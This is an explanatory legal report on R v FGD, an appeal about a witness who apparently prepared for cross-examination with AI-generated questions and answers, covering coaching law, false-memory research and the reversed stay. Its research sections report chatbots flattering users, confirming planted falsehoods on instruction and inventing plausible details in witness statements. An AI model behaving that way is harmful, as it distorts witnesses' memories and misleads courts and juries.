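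Lawful familiarisation courses already include mock cross-examinations on unrelated subjects. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to…* appears to treat AI practice on a neutral topic the same way, as distinct from preparing the substance of evidence. Bond Solon has an interest in keeping that distinction because it sells witness training, and it taught the Yarl's Wood officers. Its course for them shows what could go wrong with AI practice. If Sam has already described the robbery in the same conversation, the chatbot may set its invented accident outside a station at night, and no supervising lawyer will be there to stop it.

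A prompt asking what barristers usually ask in mistaken identity cases is harder to classify. Sam would learn that they ask about lighting, distance and time, and might start to think harder about how good the light was. CPS guidance does not let prosecutors guess at the questions a witness will face. But Sam could learn the same things from a textbook or by watching someone else's trial, and it would be strange to call that coaching. As long as she gives no details of her own case, the prompt is probably permitted.

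The summary is the least certain case of coaching. Sam may reread her own statement, but a summary leaves things out. If it omits "for a moment", she will be refreshing her memory from a firmer account than she gave the police. C's documents included a summary as well as the questions, but neither court said whether the summary alone would have been coaching.

Even asking for clearer wording can be a problem in evidence, because changing a witness's words can change their meaning. Under the Bar Council's guidance, as Slaughter and May summarise it, lawyers may not coach a client even on how to express themselves. QLS Proctor warns Australian lawyers that using a chatbot just to tidy a witness's draft may produce a document that is no longer the witness's account, and advises them to keep the first draft.

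Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* discusses a civil case in which witnesses had used ChatGPT on their statements. The court saw no compelling reason for them to use it when ordinary spell-checkers existed. It could not be sure that the words were the witnesses' own, so it treated the evidence with caution. Reed Smith comments that a court may be unable to tell afterwards whether the help was cosmetic or influenced the substance.

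R v Jerome Gibson, a criminal appeal from September 2026, shows how much can change even when the facts come from a person's own account. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) explains that a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted a judge to weep and the offender to get the highest sentence. A victim personal statement describes the effects of a crime and is not evidence of guilt, and the victim did not write the prompt. Sam's request would be far more modest, but it could also change the emphasis of an account without adding a new event.

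The remaining prompts are easier to classify. A list of the weak parts of Sam's account would show her directly what Judge LJ feared a witness might pick up by accident. Practising answers about the robbery is rehearsal, and answers written for her would be close to what the documents on C's phone contained. The only real doubt is about a list of likely questions without answers. The Bar Council says that a barrister who supplied one would break the conduct rule, but that rule does not cover Sam or her chatbot. The Court of Appeal was also considering a document that contained both questions and answers.

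A witness who tries to stay near the top of the table may fail, because chatbots often end a reply by offering to do more. Sam could ask what happens in cross-examination, be offered draft answers, and type "yes please". The chatbot could also give her answers without offering first, even if she had asked only for general help. The Recorder and the appeal judges assessed C's documents without seeing any prompts, which suggests that a court will look mainly at what the witness received. A careful request would help to show that the witness was honest, but they would still have the answers in mind.

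### The advice to avoid AI altogether

May's advice covers every prompt in the table, including the first. She wrote that people due to give evidence, whichever side calls them, "should be firmly discouraged" from getting ready with the help of AI. She did not limit that advice to preparing answers or discussing the facts of the case.

This is much wider than the ban on coaching, but weaker. It is advice about what people should tell witnesses, it played no part in deciding the appeal, and it sets no penalty for people who ignore it. If Sam asks a chatbot who sits where in court, she has gone against the advice without being coached.

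Only one of May's reasons concerns the quality of the evidence. She said that preparing with AI could cause unfairness, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding evidence. Her other reasons concern the witness's privacy. A complainant's use of AI may lead to a more intrusive search of their online activity and may expose personal information in ways they never expected. Those risks can arise even if the chatbot never suggests an answer, for example when a complainant describes the night in question and asks only for reassurance.

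Lawyers have passed the advice on in different forms. Dechert say without qualification that witnesses should not use AI in preparing to give evidence, whether spoken or written. Peters & Peters advise solicitors to tell witnesses not to use it to "rehearse, refine or test" their evidence, and to keep a record of the warning. Bond Solon limit the advice to the substance of the evidence. The last two versions are closer to the law on coaching, while Dechert's is closer to what May wrote.

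There is a good case for the blanket version because it is short and does not require a frightened witness to apply a distinction that lawyers find difficult. It also covers conversations that drift from court procedure to suggested answers.

An instruction not to use AI disadvantages people who have little other help, because it steers them away from harmless explanations as well as from coaching. It is also hard to follow literally now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results, since someone who searches for "what happens in cross-examination" may use AI without having chosen to. Telling witnesses never to enter anything about the events or their evidence into a chatbot would be almost as simple. It would prevent most of the coaching and protect the most sensitive information, while still letting witnesses find out how a court works.

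## What a chatbot can do to a witness's memory and answers

The judges in Momodou banned coaching because of how they believed it affects evidence, but they cited no psychological research. Researchers have since begun to test how chatbots affect people's memories of things they have seen. None of their experiments used documents like those on C's phone, but several tested something similar.

A chatbot could change a witness's testimony in three ways. Sam, the robbery witness, told the police that she saw the robber's face "for a moment". If a chatbot mentions a scar, Sam may later remember one that she never saw. If it tells her that her account is strong, she may feel surer of it even though her memory hasn't changed. Practising with it may also make her answers more polished without changing her memory or her confidence.

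A chatbot can introduce false details, which make a witness's evidence wrong. It can also make the witness more confident or their answers more polished, and either may lead a jury to give the evidence more weight than it deserves. But polish may also help a truthful, frightened witness say what they mean. Most of the research is about false details.

### A chatbot instructed to mislead

Lawyers discussing R v FGD have cited the experiment in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024). One of those colleagues, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, is known for earlier work showing that the wording of a question can change what a witness remembers. In one of her studies, people who had watched a video of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question used the word "hit"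 or "contacted".

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 adults online and showed each of them a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop, lasting two and a half minutes. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, the participants were split at random into four groups of 50:

- The control group went on to the memory test without any questioning.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form. Five of these contained something false. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.
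- The scripted chatbot group answered the same 25 questions, put to them one at a time by a chatbot that made no comment on the answers.
- The GPT-4 group also answered those questions in a chat, but here OpenAI's GPT-4 model commented on what they said.

The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to support the false details. When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, GPT-4 told them they were correct, mentioned the car again, and called their attention to detail "commendable". Another participant rightly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

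Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of them retook it a week later. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false points. The table shows the average share of those points each group accepted.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

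These are percentages of the false points, not of the people, although the paper sometimes describes 36.4% as the proportion of users who were misled. In the first test, the GPT-4 group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, a figure QLS Proctor repeated in its article on R v FGD. A week later the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled while the GPT-4 group's had stayed level. Some of that increase is probably ordinary forgetting, and the first test may also have suggested the false ideas to the control group.

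The difference between the two chatbots matters most for a case like C's. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so there is little sign that the chat format alone does harm. Adding comments raised the false-memory rate from 26.8% to 36.4%. The increase was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that what a chatbot tells people about their answers affects their memories.

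The rates do not apply to the Lewes case. The researchers wrote the false details and told GPT-4 to defend them, whereas C's tool apparently summarised C's own account and proposed answers, and nobody has suggested that anyone set it up to mislead. The participants had watched a stranger's robbery on a screen a few minutes earlier, while C was recalling something from their own life that they had described to the police years before. GPT-4 is also an old model. This early experiment shows that a chatbot can plant false memories when instructed to, but it does not estimate how often this happens when a witness asks for help.

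### Later experiments, with honest and ordinary chatbots

Several of the same researchers next compared a misleading chatbot with an honest one. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news-style article and then either did nothing more, read an AI-written summary of it, or discussed it with a chatbot. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots included false points among the true ones. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that each of the five groups had 36 people, that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK, and that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

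People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had more false memories than any other group, including those who had talked to the honest chatbot. This again suggests that the content of the conversation causes the false memories. The evidence on misleading summaries is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, they increased false memories, but Hedrih describes the increase as too small to rule out chance. The discrepancy matters here because one of C's documents was partly a summary. The study tested memory of an article immediately after reading it, not memory of an event.

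The MIT Media Lab, where the group works, also lists a 200-person experiment on AI-altered pictures. Participants who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the original images again. C's documents were text, so this result is more relevant to witnesses who edit their photographs.

A chatbot can also improve a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot that asks the brief questions a British police officer would ask at a crime scene and stores the replies without judging them. Ninety mock witnesses saw an event. Ten minutes later, a third answered the chatbot's questions, a third answered a person's, and the rest answered none. All of them had a full interview with a person a week later.

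| First account | Correct details recalled, out of 111 | Accuracy of what they recalled |
|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 57 | 89% |
| To a person | 52 | 90% |
| None | 38 | 85% |

The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about invented details. According to its text, people who had given an early account gave fewer of them, but in its table the group with no early account has the fewest.

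The benefit probably arose because recalling an event soon afterwards helps to fix it in memory. That would not have helped C, who turned to AI years after the night in question. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat every conversation between a witness and a chatbot as harmful, and to distinguish tools that ask open questions and accept the answers from tools that supply answers.

*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to what an ordinary witness might do at home. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second security video of a shop robbery, waited 15 minutes, and then wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used GPT-4 without added instructions. The other 15 used a version with instructions based on official guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses, so that it would ask, for example, what colour a car was rather than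 whether it was red. An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

The two groups averaged almost the same score, 24.23 for the ordinary version and 24.20 for the guided one. The study had no group without AI, so the scores cannot show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed anyone's memory. People who had used the ordinary version took a harsher view of the intruder. Ordinary GPT-4 may have made them harsher, or the guided version may have made the others milder. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

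The interviews are more useful than the scores. Ordinary GPT-4 added things that were not in the video without being told to. One participant noticed that it had mentioned a voice, although the video was silent, and had it corrected. The same person was less sure about other additions that seemed roughly right: "I just didn’t know how to correct it". Zhou and colleagues found that participants generally caught the obvious inventions but were uncertain about plausible ones, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes, and tended to blame their own memory.

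This could matter in the Lewes trial, because C was under the influence of alcohol and drugs on the night in question. A witness with gaps in their memory is less able to reject a plausible addition. But it is unclear from May's judgment whether the summary on C's phone added anything to what C had typed.

Ordinary GPT-4 also asked one participant whether the intruder had an accomplice acting as a lookout, and the participant found this helpful. A question like that suggests a lookout to the witness whether or not there was one. Cross-examination questions often do the same, since the barrister's job is to suggest a different version of events. The 24 questions could therefore have suggested things to C even without the answers.

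### Reassurance and confidence

Chatbots tend to agree with their users instead of correcting them, which researchers call sycophancy. Chan and colleagues describe sycophancy as a critical factor in their results, but their experiment did not measure it because they had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false answers. In the exchange about the tattoo, GPT-4 contradicted a participant who was right to be doubtful, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed.

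QLS Proctor puts the point more strongly, saying that AI tools are "tuned to validate, not argue" and will reassure any witness who asks them to check an account, but it offers no measurements. The claim is plausible and fits the introduction to the AI documents, which said, before the summary, that it would show C how strong and consistent their account was. But C's account may really have been strong and consistent. One way to find out would be to give the same chatbot a weak, contradictory account and see whether it praised that too. Nobody can do this without knowing which chatbot C used, and a sycophancy score for another chatbot would be a poor substitute because models differ and companies keep changing them.

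A chatbot may reassure people without praising them. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study used the guided version, which the researchers had designed to be neutral. The participant said that it encouraged them to talk and never said they were wrong, so "I just assumed that I was right for the moment".

It is less clear whether reassurance makes witnesses more confident in court. Chan and colleagues report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, with average scores of 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. But any false memory that counted scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 is possible only if people with no false memories were scored as zero. The GPT-4 group's higher average must then partly reflect more people having false memories, not just greater confidence in them.

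For someone like C, the effect on confidence in unchanged memories is more relevant, and the same experiment found none. Average confidence in true memories was 2.26 in the GPT-4 group and 2.28 in the control group, even though GPT-4 also had instructions to confirm correct answers. Those scores may have been too near the top of the scale to rise much. Hedrih reports that in the later study with the news articles, talking to the misleading chatbot was associated with lower confidence in true memories.

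Zhou and colleagues also measured confidence by asking participants how clearly they understood what had happened in the video. With the guided version, people who felt clearer tended to score better on the facts (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). With the ordinary version, people who felt clearer did not tend to score better, but they did tend to think GPT-4 had been accurate (0.66). Groups of 13 and 15 are too small to establish this pattern, but it would be worrying if it held up in a larger study, because juries often take a witness's certainty as a sign that they are right.

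There is little evidence that a chatbot's praise makes people more confident in an account that hasn't changed. The worry is mostly a guess in C's case, though a reasonable one, since C's documents contained praise.

### Remembering which words are one's own

A witness who has prepared with a chatbot may be asked in court whether an answer came from them or from the AI, and even an honest witness might not know. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of ideas for solving problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. The participants did some of this alone and some with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

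Participants were best at identifying the source when they had done everything themselves, and worst when the work was a mix of theirs and the AI's. When the idea had come from the AI and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than when the person had done both. For example, if someone was right nine times out of ten about their own work, odds 95% lower would mean being right about three times out of ten. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

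The mixed case is close to that of a witness who reads a suggested answer and then puts it into their own words. However, the task had nothing to do with crime, and remembering who thought of an idea differs from remembering an event. If the result carries over, C could have given a sincere but wrong answer when asked which parts of their evidence came from the AI documents. The documents would be a better guide to this than C's memory of them.

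### Other witnesses, and preparing for cross-examination

People influence each other's memories too. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft, alone or in pairs. The members of each pair unknowingly saw slightly different versions, then discussed what they had seen. They later recalled the theft less accurately than the students who had watched alone, and their accounts became more alike. Judge LJ feared this effect when witnesses train as a group.

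About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all 22 students. Afterwards the two groups were equally accurate, but students in both had changed many of their answers, including correct ones. The study is very small, but it gives reason not to assume that cross-examination will correct a memory that someone else has influenced.

The result applies only partly to C. A fellow witness can pass on a different version of events, whereas a chatbot normally has only what its user typed. That changes if someone gives it several people's accounts. QLS Proctor warns that an AI tool asked to turn such accounts into statements may make them more consistent with one another, because it is designed to produce coherent text. There is no sign that C had given the chatbot anyone else's account.

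Research on preparing witnesses for cross-examination has had mixed results. In *Evidence in Court*, Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012) report the experiment that Soanes described, in which written guidance made mock witnesses more accurate. They suggest that warning witnesses about barristers' misleading tactics could help to "immunize" them. The idea is that a witness who recognises a trick question can spend more effort on remembering and less on working out what is going on.

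Eight years later Wheatcroft tried again with a different colleague and did not find the benefit. Gous and Wheatcroft (2020), in *Directive Leading Questions and Preparation Technique Effects on Witness Accuracy*, showed 60 mock witnesses a video of a hit-and-run. Some then read a guidance booklet, some did a rapport-building exercise, and some had no preparation. In cross-examination, half of the witnesses faced questions that pressed for a particular answer, such as "The car was red, wasn't it?", and the others faced gentler leading questions. The pressing questions harmed accuracy more, and neither kind of preparation improved it. With only about ten people in each of the six combinations, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

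General guidance may help witnesses to be accurate, and neither study found that it did any harm. A chatbot could provide much the same guidance as a booklet. But C's documents offered a list of questions about C's own evidence, with answers, and neither experiment tested that kind of preparation.

### Polished answers

A suggested answer may be most useful to a witness who remembers clearly what happened but is afraid of saying it badly. This effect has less evidence behind it than the others. None of the chatbot experiments above asked jurors to judge testimony, so they cannot show whether preparing with AI makes a witness more convincing.

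Zhou and colleagues recorded how participants used GPT-4. Some handed in a statement that GPT-4 had written entirely, while others wrote their own and used it only to tidy the language. One participant complained that GPT-4's version was "dramatized" and "like a script", and a jury might notice this too.

Speaking in court is also harder than handing in a statement. C could not have read the answers out, and would have had to remember them while a barrister asked questions in a different order and different words. The Yarl's Wood trial showed that even hours of training do not guarantee a polished performance.

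*The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact* offers a good design for testing this. Eighty people saw a staged theft and then tried to pick out the thief from a set of pictures. A "prosecutor" suggested that half of those who had chosen correctly, and half of those who had chosen an innocent person, rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination. In groups, 152 mock jurors then watched some of the witnesses being cross-examined. Replacing the prosecutor's advice with a chatbot's questions and answers would bring the experiment close to C's situation. Because the researchers know which witnesses are right, they could check whether the preparation helps mistaken witnesses as much as accurate ones.

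Nobody has measured what the AI documents did to C's evidence. C's police interview predates them, so any effect would be on C's answers in cross-examination. Someone with the transcript could look for phrases that appear in both the suggested answers and C's replies. If a phrase matched, C probably borrowed the wording, but might have used it to describe something they had remembered all along. Even without a match, C could have gone into the witness box surer of their account than they had been before.

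## Why the trial was stopped and why the Court of Appeal reversed that

The defence asked the Recorder to halt the trial because nobody knew how far the AI documents had changed C's answers. R's barrister, Mr Whitehouse, argued that cross-examination could not separate C's own evidence from what someone else had supplied. The Recorder agreed that a fair trial was impossible. The appeal judges thought a jury could deal with the problem if it knew about it. They were probably right, although some of their reasons depend on facts that no court has yet established.

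### The two grounds for a stay

A stay stops a prosecution without deciding whether the defendant is guilty. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Maxwell* (2010), Lord Dyson described two grounds for one. A judge may stay a case if the defendant cannot receive a fair trial, or if holding the trial would offend the court's sense of justice and propriety, even if the trial itself would be fair. Lawyers call these the two limbs of abuse of process, but this report calls them the "fair-trial ground" and the "integrity ground".

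On the integrity ground, the judge weighs the public interest in trying people accused of serious crimes against the damage to public confidence in the courts. On the fair-trial ground, the judge does no such weighing and must stop the case if a fair trial is impossible, however serious the charge. Once the Recorder had concluded that a fair trial was impossible, the seriousness of the rape allegation could not have justified continuing.

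Whitehouse relied only on the fair-trial ground. The integrity ground would have been difficult for him. In *R v Katie Ng & Anor* (2024), the Lady Chief Justice, Lady Carr, said in the Court of Appeal that a judge considering that ground must first look for misconduct by the prosecuting authorities, and that incompetence or negligence is not enough. C was a witness who had apparently acted alone, and May records no suggestion that police or prosecutors were involved with the AI documents.

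The judges in Momodou accepted that third parties could make a fair trial impossible "in an extreme case", even where the prosecution was blameless, so the fair-trial ground does not require prosecution misconduct. The third party they had in mind was Group 4, which had arranged the officers' training, but the principle is broad enough to cover a witness who prepares with a chatbot.

The defendant has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a fair trial is impossible. Lady Carr repeated this in the Court of Appeal in *R v HGF* (2026), six weeks before the judgment in R v FGD. She added that fairness requires courts to convict the guilty as well as to acquit anyone whose guilt is in reasonable doubt.

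### How the Recorder got from coaching to a stay

The Recorder had to decide whether coaching had taken place and, if so, whether R could still have a fair trial. The hearing began with a long discussion of coaching. The prosecution barrister, Mr Lamb, had argued in writing that the trial could deal with any difficulties the AI documents caused. But when the Recorder said he was satisfied there had been coaching, Lamb's position seemed to change. He said it was for the Recorder to decide how to proceed, but he could see perhaps "only one way forward for the case", "essentially by not proceeding".

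It is unclear whether Lamb meant to concede the application. He said "perhaps", and he left the decision to the Recorder. May calls his response an "apparent concession" that the Recorder "understood" him to have made. Either way, Lamb was the only barrister in the room who might have argued for continuing the trial, and he was no longer clearly doing so.

The Recorder said he could not see what remedy was available once there had been coaching. After thinking about it overnight, he gave his reasons orally. He adopted the defence's arguments, quoted the statement in Momodou that witness training is prohibited, and concluded that R could not have a fair trial.

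That reasoning is missing a step, because the ban on coaching witnesses does not specify what a judge should do when someone has broken it. The Court of Appeal addressed that question in Momodou, a few paragraphs before the passage the Recorder quoted. The trial judge in that case had known about the officers' training and refused to stay the prosecution, and the Court of Appeal held that he was right. The extracts from the Recorder's ruling that May reproduces do not mention this part of the decision.

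### The prosecution's right of appeal

Since April 2005, section 58 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* has allowed prosecutors to appeal against a ruling that ends a Crown Court case, if the judge made it before starting to sum up for the jury. The prosecution must immediately tell the judge that it intends to appeal, or ask for time to decide. According to the CPS guidance *Appeals*, prosecutors usually get until the next working day, and a senior CPS lawyer must authorise the appeal. The ruling has no effect in the meantime.

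By the time it gives notice, the prosecution must also have promised to accept the defendant's acquittal if it abandons the appeal or fails to get permission for it. Without this promise, which the CPS calls the "acquittal guarantee", the prosecution cannot appeal. If the Court of Appeal upholds the ruling, the Act requires it to acquit the defendant. The prosecution therefore risked a final acquittal by appealing, but in practice it had little more to lose because the stay had already stopped its case.

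After receiving notice of an appeal, the judge decides whether to expedite it. The judge can adjourn the trial and keep the jury for an expedited appeal, or discharge the jury for a slower one. *R v Monwar Hussain* (2026), the Norwich rape case that May also heard, is an example of an expedited appeal. The trial judge stayed the trial on 1 April, and the prosecution gave notice the next day. The Court of Appeal reversed him on 16 April, in time for the same jury to return on the 20th.

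At Lewes the Recorder discharged the jury, which the Act permits only when the appeal is not expedited. May does not give the Recorder's reasons, but the likely one is that the appeal would keep the jurors waiting too long. They had already waited some days for the phone download. The appeal's case number is lower than the Norwich one, so if the court numbers its cases in order, the prosecution gave notice at Lewes by about 2 April, at least nine weeks before the judgment.

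When appeal judges reverse a stay, they can order the old trial to resume or a new one to take place, and can acquit the defendant only if neither would be fair. The jury at Lewes had been discharged, so the case had to start again.

Section 67 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* allows the appeal judges to reverse a ruling only if the trial judge got the law wrong, relied on a mistaken legal principle, or made an unreasonable decision. The CPS warns its prosecutors that this is a high bar. Where the judge had a discretion, the appeal judges cannot reverse the ruling just because they or another judge might have used it differently.

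The Act restricts reporting of these appeals until the trial ends so that a future jury does not read about them, but the court can lift the restriction.

### What each side argued

Jarvis, for the prosecution, first argued that if Lamb had accepted that coaching by AI always makes a trial irretrievably unfair, Lamb was wrong to do so and the Recorder was wrong to agree. A fair trial is impossible only when the trial process cannot deal with the harm to the defendant. Jarvis suggested several ways the trial process could have dealt with it, including giving the defence more time, showing the jury the AI documents and recalling C for questions about them.

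Whitehouse replied that the Recorder had considered the options and found that none would work. He also pointed out that some of Jarvis's alternatives would have ended the trial anyway. C was the only prosecution witness, so excluding C's evidence would have left nothing to put to the jury. He said that even the firmest direction warning the jury would fail, because the suggested answers concerned the central parts of C's evidence and the jurors would have no way to assess how much the documents had influenced it.

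A stay was not the natural choice, even though Whitehouse was right that excluding all of C's evidence would have ended the case. A judge asked to exclude evidence has to consider which evidence is affected and why. At Lewes, that question would have led quickly to the police interview, which C had given long before using AI. The Recorder went straight to a stay and so never had to consider the interview separately from the cross-examination.

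### Why the appeal judges reversed the stay

May started from the principle that a stay is an exceptional measure of last resort. She took this partly from Ng, in which a judge at Canterbury stayed an assault case after the prosecution's barrister failed to attend. The judge had "absolutely no confidence" that such absences would stop if he did nothing. The Court of Appeal reversed the stay, mainly because a stay is not a way to punish the prosecution or to improve the system. Ng supports the general warning against stays but has little to do with a coached witness.

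Momodou was more useful to her. The judges in that case said that difficulties for the defence, even great ones, are "almost always capable of being addressed by the trial process itself". The usual method is to tell the jury about the problem, through witnesses or agreed facts, and let the barristers and the judge explain what it means for the case. The court was confident that juries "lean over backwards" to stop the prosecution benefiting from any unfairness.

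May could not tell from the written arguments, the hearing or the Recorder's reasons which alternatives to stopping the trial he had considered. She particularly wanted to know why he thought a jury could not safely decide whether to believe C after seeing the AI documents and hearing a strong warning from the judge. She asked barristers on both sides in future cases to raise every possible remedy so that the judge can rule on each one.

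According to Peters & Peters, the Recorder's mistake was to treat the finding of coaching as decisive. That fits his remark that he could see no remedy, though May's criticism leaves open the possibility that the Recorder had weighed the alternatives but failed to say so.

The Recorder also appeared to have overlooked the order of events. If C started using AI only years after the police interview and the texts to friends, AI could not have influenced either. In May's view, that left only the answers in cross-examination for the jury to compare with the AI documents. She called this "precisely the kind of case" that the trial process could handle.

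Her remaining reason was that coaching usually happens in private, but this coaching had left a record, so the jury could read everything the AI "coach" had provided or receive an agreed summary.

The appeal judges concluded that the Recorder was wrong to find a fair trial impossible or, alternatively, that his decision was unreasonable. The second description seems harsh, since the prosecution's barrister had apparently accepted the ruling. May said the court could understand how the error came about, but the judges did not treat the barrister's acceptance as binding on the prosecution.

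The ruling might have been reversed even with fuller reasons. In Hussain, the police had left the investigation inactive for 30 months and lost its paper file, and witnesses had forgotten what they saw. The Norwich judge tried to remedy this with a jury direction, but decided that his draft was "nowhere near strong enough" and could not think of a better one. The Court of Appeal still reversed him and listed what a suitable direction should cover, including the effect of the delay on the defendant's memory.

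The evidence in Hussain was much broader, however. Seven witnesses from a party had described how ill the complainant was shortly before the alleged rape. May said the position would have been "quite different" if the delay had left no such witnesses. At Lewes the prosecution had only C and the texts.

### HGF, where the stay survived

May also cited HGF to show that a stay is a last resort, but did not mention that the stay in that case was upheld on appeal. HGF resembles R v FGD more than the brief citation suggests, because it also depended on whether a jury should believe one complainant.

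A woman had accused a family friend of sexually assaulting her in his hotel room. When he first spoke to the police, he said lobby cameras would support his claim that she had been flirting with him. An officer promised to look at the footage, but the police never obtained it. The prosecution still had the woman's account, photographs of red marks on her neck, and evidence that she had complained to her father soon after the alleged assault.

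The prosecution argued that the remaining evidence was enough for a trial. The Court of Appeal said the critical point was instead that the man had lost his main means of challenging the woman's account. No jury direction could put this right, because the jurors would have had to guess what the footage showed. At most, the prosecution could offer to let them infer that he believed the footage would help him, but his belief mattered only if it was correct.

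In *Staying Power* (2026), the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row took HGF to suggest that serious prejudice is easier to prove than most lawyers think. On that reading, R had a reasonable argument. Cross-examination was the main way to challenge C, and the coaching may have made it less effective. A jury would also have to guess how C would have answered without the AI documents. May does not record whether Whitehouse put the argument this way.

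HGF differs in an important way, though, because neither the jury nor the defence could ever use the missing footage. At Lewes, the coaching may have weakened cross-examination, but the phone download also gave the defence new material. Its barrister could ask C about the AI documents, and the jury could compare them with C's answers and with the police interview.

R lost the chance to question C before any rehearsal, and the documents could not restore it. The judges in R v Sarwar had criticised this loss of "freshness" but still upheld the convictions. A loss of freshness also seems less serious than the permanent loss of the defence's best evidence.

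The Recorder's reasons also gave May's court much less to defer to than the court in HGF had. The trial judge in that case had explained why no jury direction would work, and the Court of Appeal held that she was entitled to reach that view.

### How well the court's reasons hold up

The finding about C's interview is conditional. May introduced it with "On the information we have", and followed her account of the interview and texts with "If this is right". The condition should be easy to check, because the police will know when they recorded the interview and the files on C's phone may show when the AI documents were created. Unless C used AI far earlier than anyone has suggested, it did not influence the interview.

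The idea that *only* the cross-examination was affected is a bigger difficulty, because a jury uses cross-examination to decide whether to believe what the witness said earlier. Suppose Sam, the robbery witness, told the police she saw the robber's face "for a moment", and the defence barrister asks how a moment could be enough. If Sam gives a persuasive answer that a chatbot wrote, the jury may trust her original statement more, even though it hasn't changed. Similarly, coached answers from C could have made an uncoached interview more convincing.

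The record of the coaching is also less complete than May's description might suggest. It covers what the chatbot wrote, but the court did not know what C had typed. C's prompts could show whether C asked for reassurance, for likely questions, or for a better answer on a point that worried C. The introduction to the documents implied that there may also have been other sections.

This part of her reasoning also depends on AI having written the documents, which the defence did not accept. If a person wrote them, that person may also have spoken to C and left no record. The coaching would then look much more like the private coaching she contrasted with this case.

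Whitehouse's best point was that nobody could separate C's own evidence from the suggested answers. May did not answer it directly, saying only that the jury could assess C's replies against the documents. That comparison might reveal a borrowed phrase, but not what C would have said without the suggested answers.

The burden of proof provides a better answer. If jurors cannot tell whether an important answer came from C's memory or from the AI documents, they should give it less weight, and if that leaves them unsure of guilt, they must acquit. The uncertainty weakens the prosecution's case, and R does not have to prove that any particular answer was coached. A trial can be fair to a defendant even when it is impossible to separate memory from preparation in part of the evidence against him, as long as the jury knows this.

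This depends on jurors being able to discount a convincing answer after learning where it may have come from. The judges in Momodou said "experience" showed that juries could be trusted with such problems, but they cited no research in that passage. If jurors cannot do this, Whitehouse's objection is much stronger.

One detail of the Momodou trial also helps R. The judge there refused to stay the whole prosecution, but he withdrew the case against one defendant because the evidence against him "largely consisted" of witnesses who had received training. May mentioned this in brackets and noted that the report gave no further details. The case against R rested almost entirely on one coached witness, so on its face it looks more like the case the judge withdrew than the ones he left to the jury.

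C's interview is the best reason to treat R's case differently, because it gave the jury a full account from before the coaching. It is a stronger reason than the written record. Without the interview, the jury would have had little from C to compare with the AI documents except a few texts. Dechert similarly treat R v FGD as a case whose facts allowed the court to cure the prejudice, and warn that this "will not always be the case".

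### The stay in February 2026

Earlier that year, another judge had halted a trial over coaching by a lawyer. Mountford Chambers' *Charles Hannaford Secures Stay for Abuse of Process in Multi-Handed Re-Trial* (2026) describes a case with three defendants that was listed for trial for a third time. The defendants alleged that the prosecution's previous barrister had coached the complainant on both earlier occasions. The judge found that coaching had occurred and stayed the case on both the fair-trial and integrity grounds.

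The account, dated 19 February 2026, comes from the chambers of one of the defence barristers. It omits the name of the court, the charge and any mention of an appeal, so it is unclear whether a higher court reviewed the ruling.

That judge's reasoning on the fair-trial ground was close to the Recorder's. According to Mountford Chambers, the judge ruled that no direction to the jury, however carefully worded, could restore the complainant's contaminated account. After R v FGD, a court would not accept this without asking whether the complainant had given a recorded interview before the coaching and whether anyone had kept a note of what the barrister said. The chambers' report does not cover either point.

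The two cases differ mainly on the integrity ground. In the February case, the person found to have coached the complainant was acting for the prosecution, and the judge held that the misconduct "crosses the line where the court should decline to countenance a trial". A jury direction cannot answer that objection, because it applies even if the jury could reach a fair verdict. If a prosecutor had given C the same 24 questions and answers, R could have asked for a stay on this ground too, and C's earlier interview would not have been enough to defeat the application.

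## How a jury trial can deal with a coached witness

A judge who follows May's advice and rules on every alternative to a stay must consider at least seven, each with its own test.

| Tool | Who usually asks for it | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adjournment | The defence | Whether the defence needs more time to prepare fairly |
| New jury | The defence, or the judge acting alone | Whether the present jury can still try the case fairly |
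| Excluding evidence | The defence | Whether the evidence would make the trial so unfair that the court ought not to admit it |
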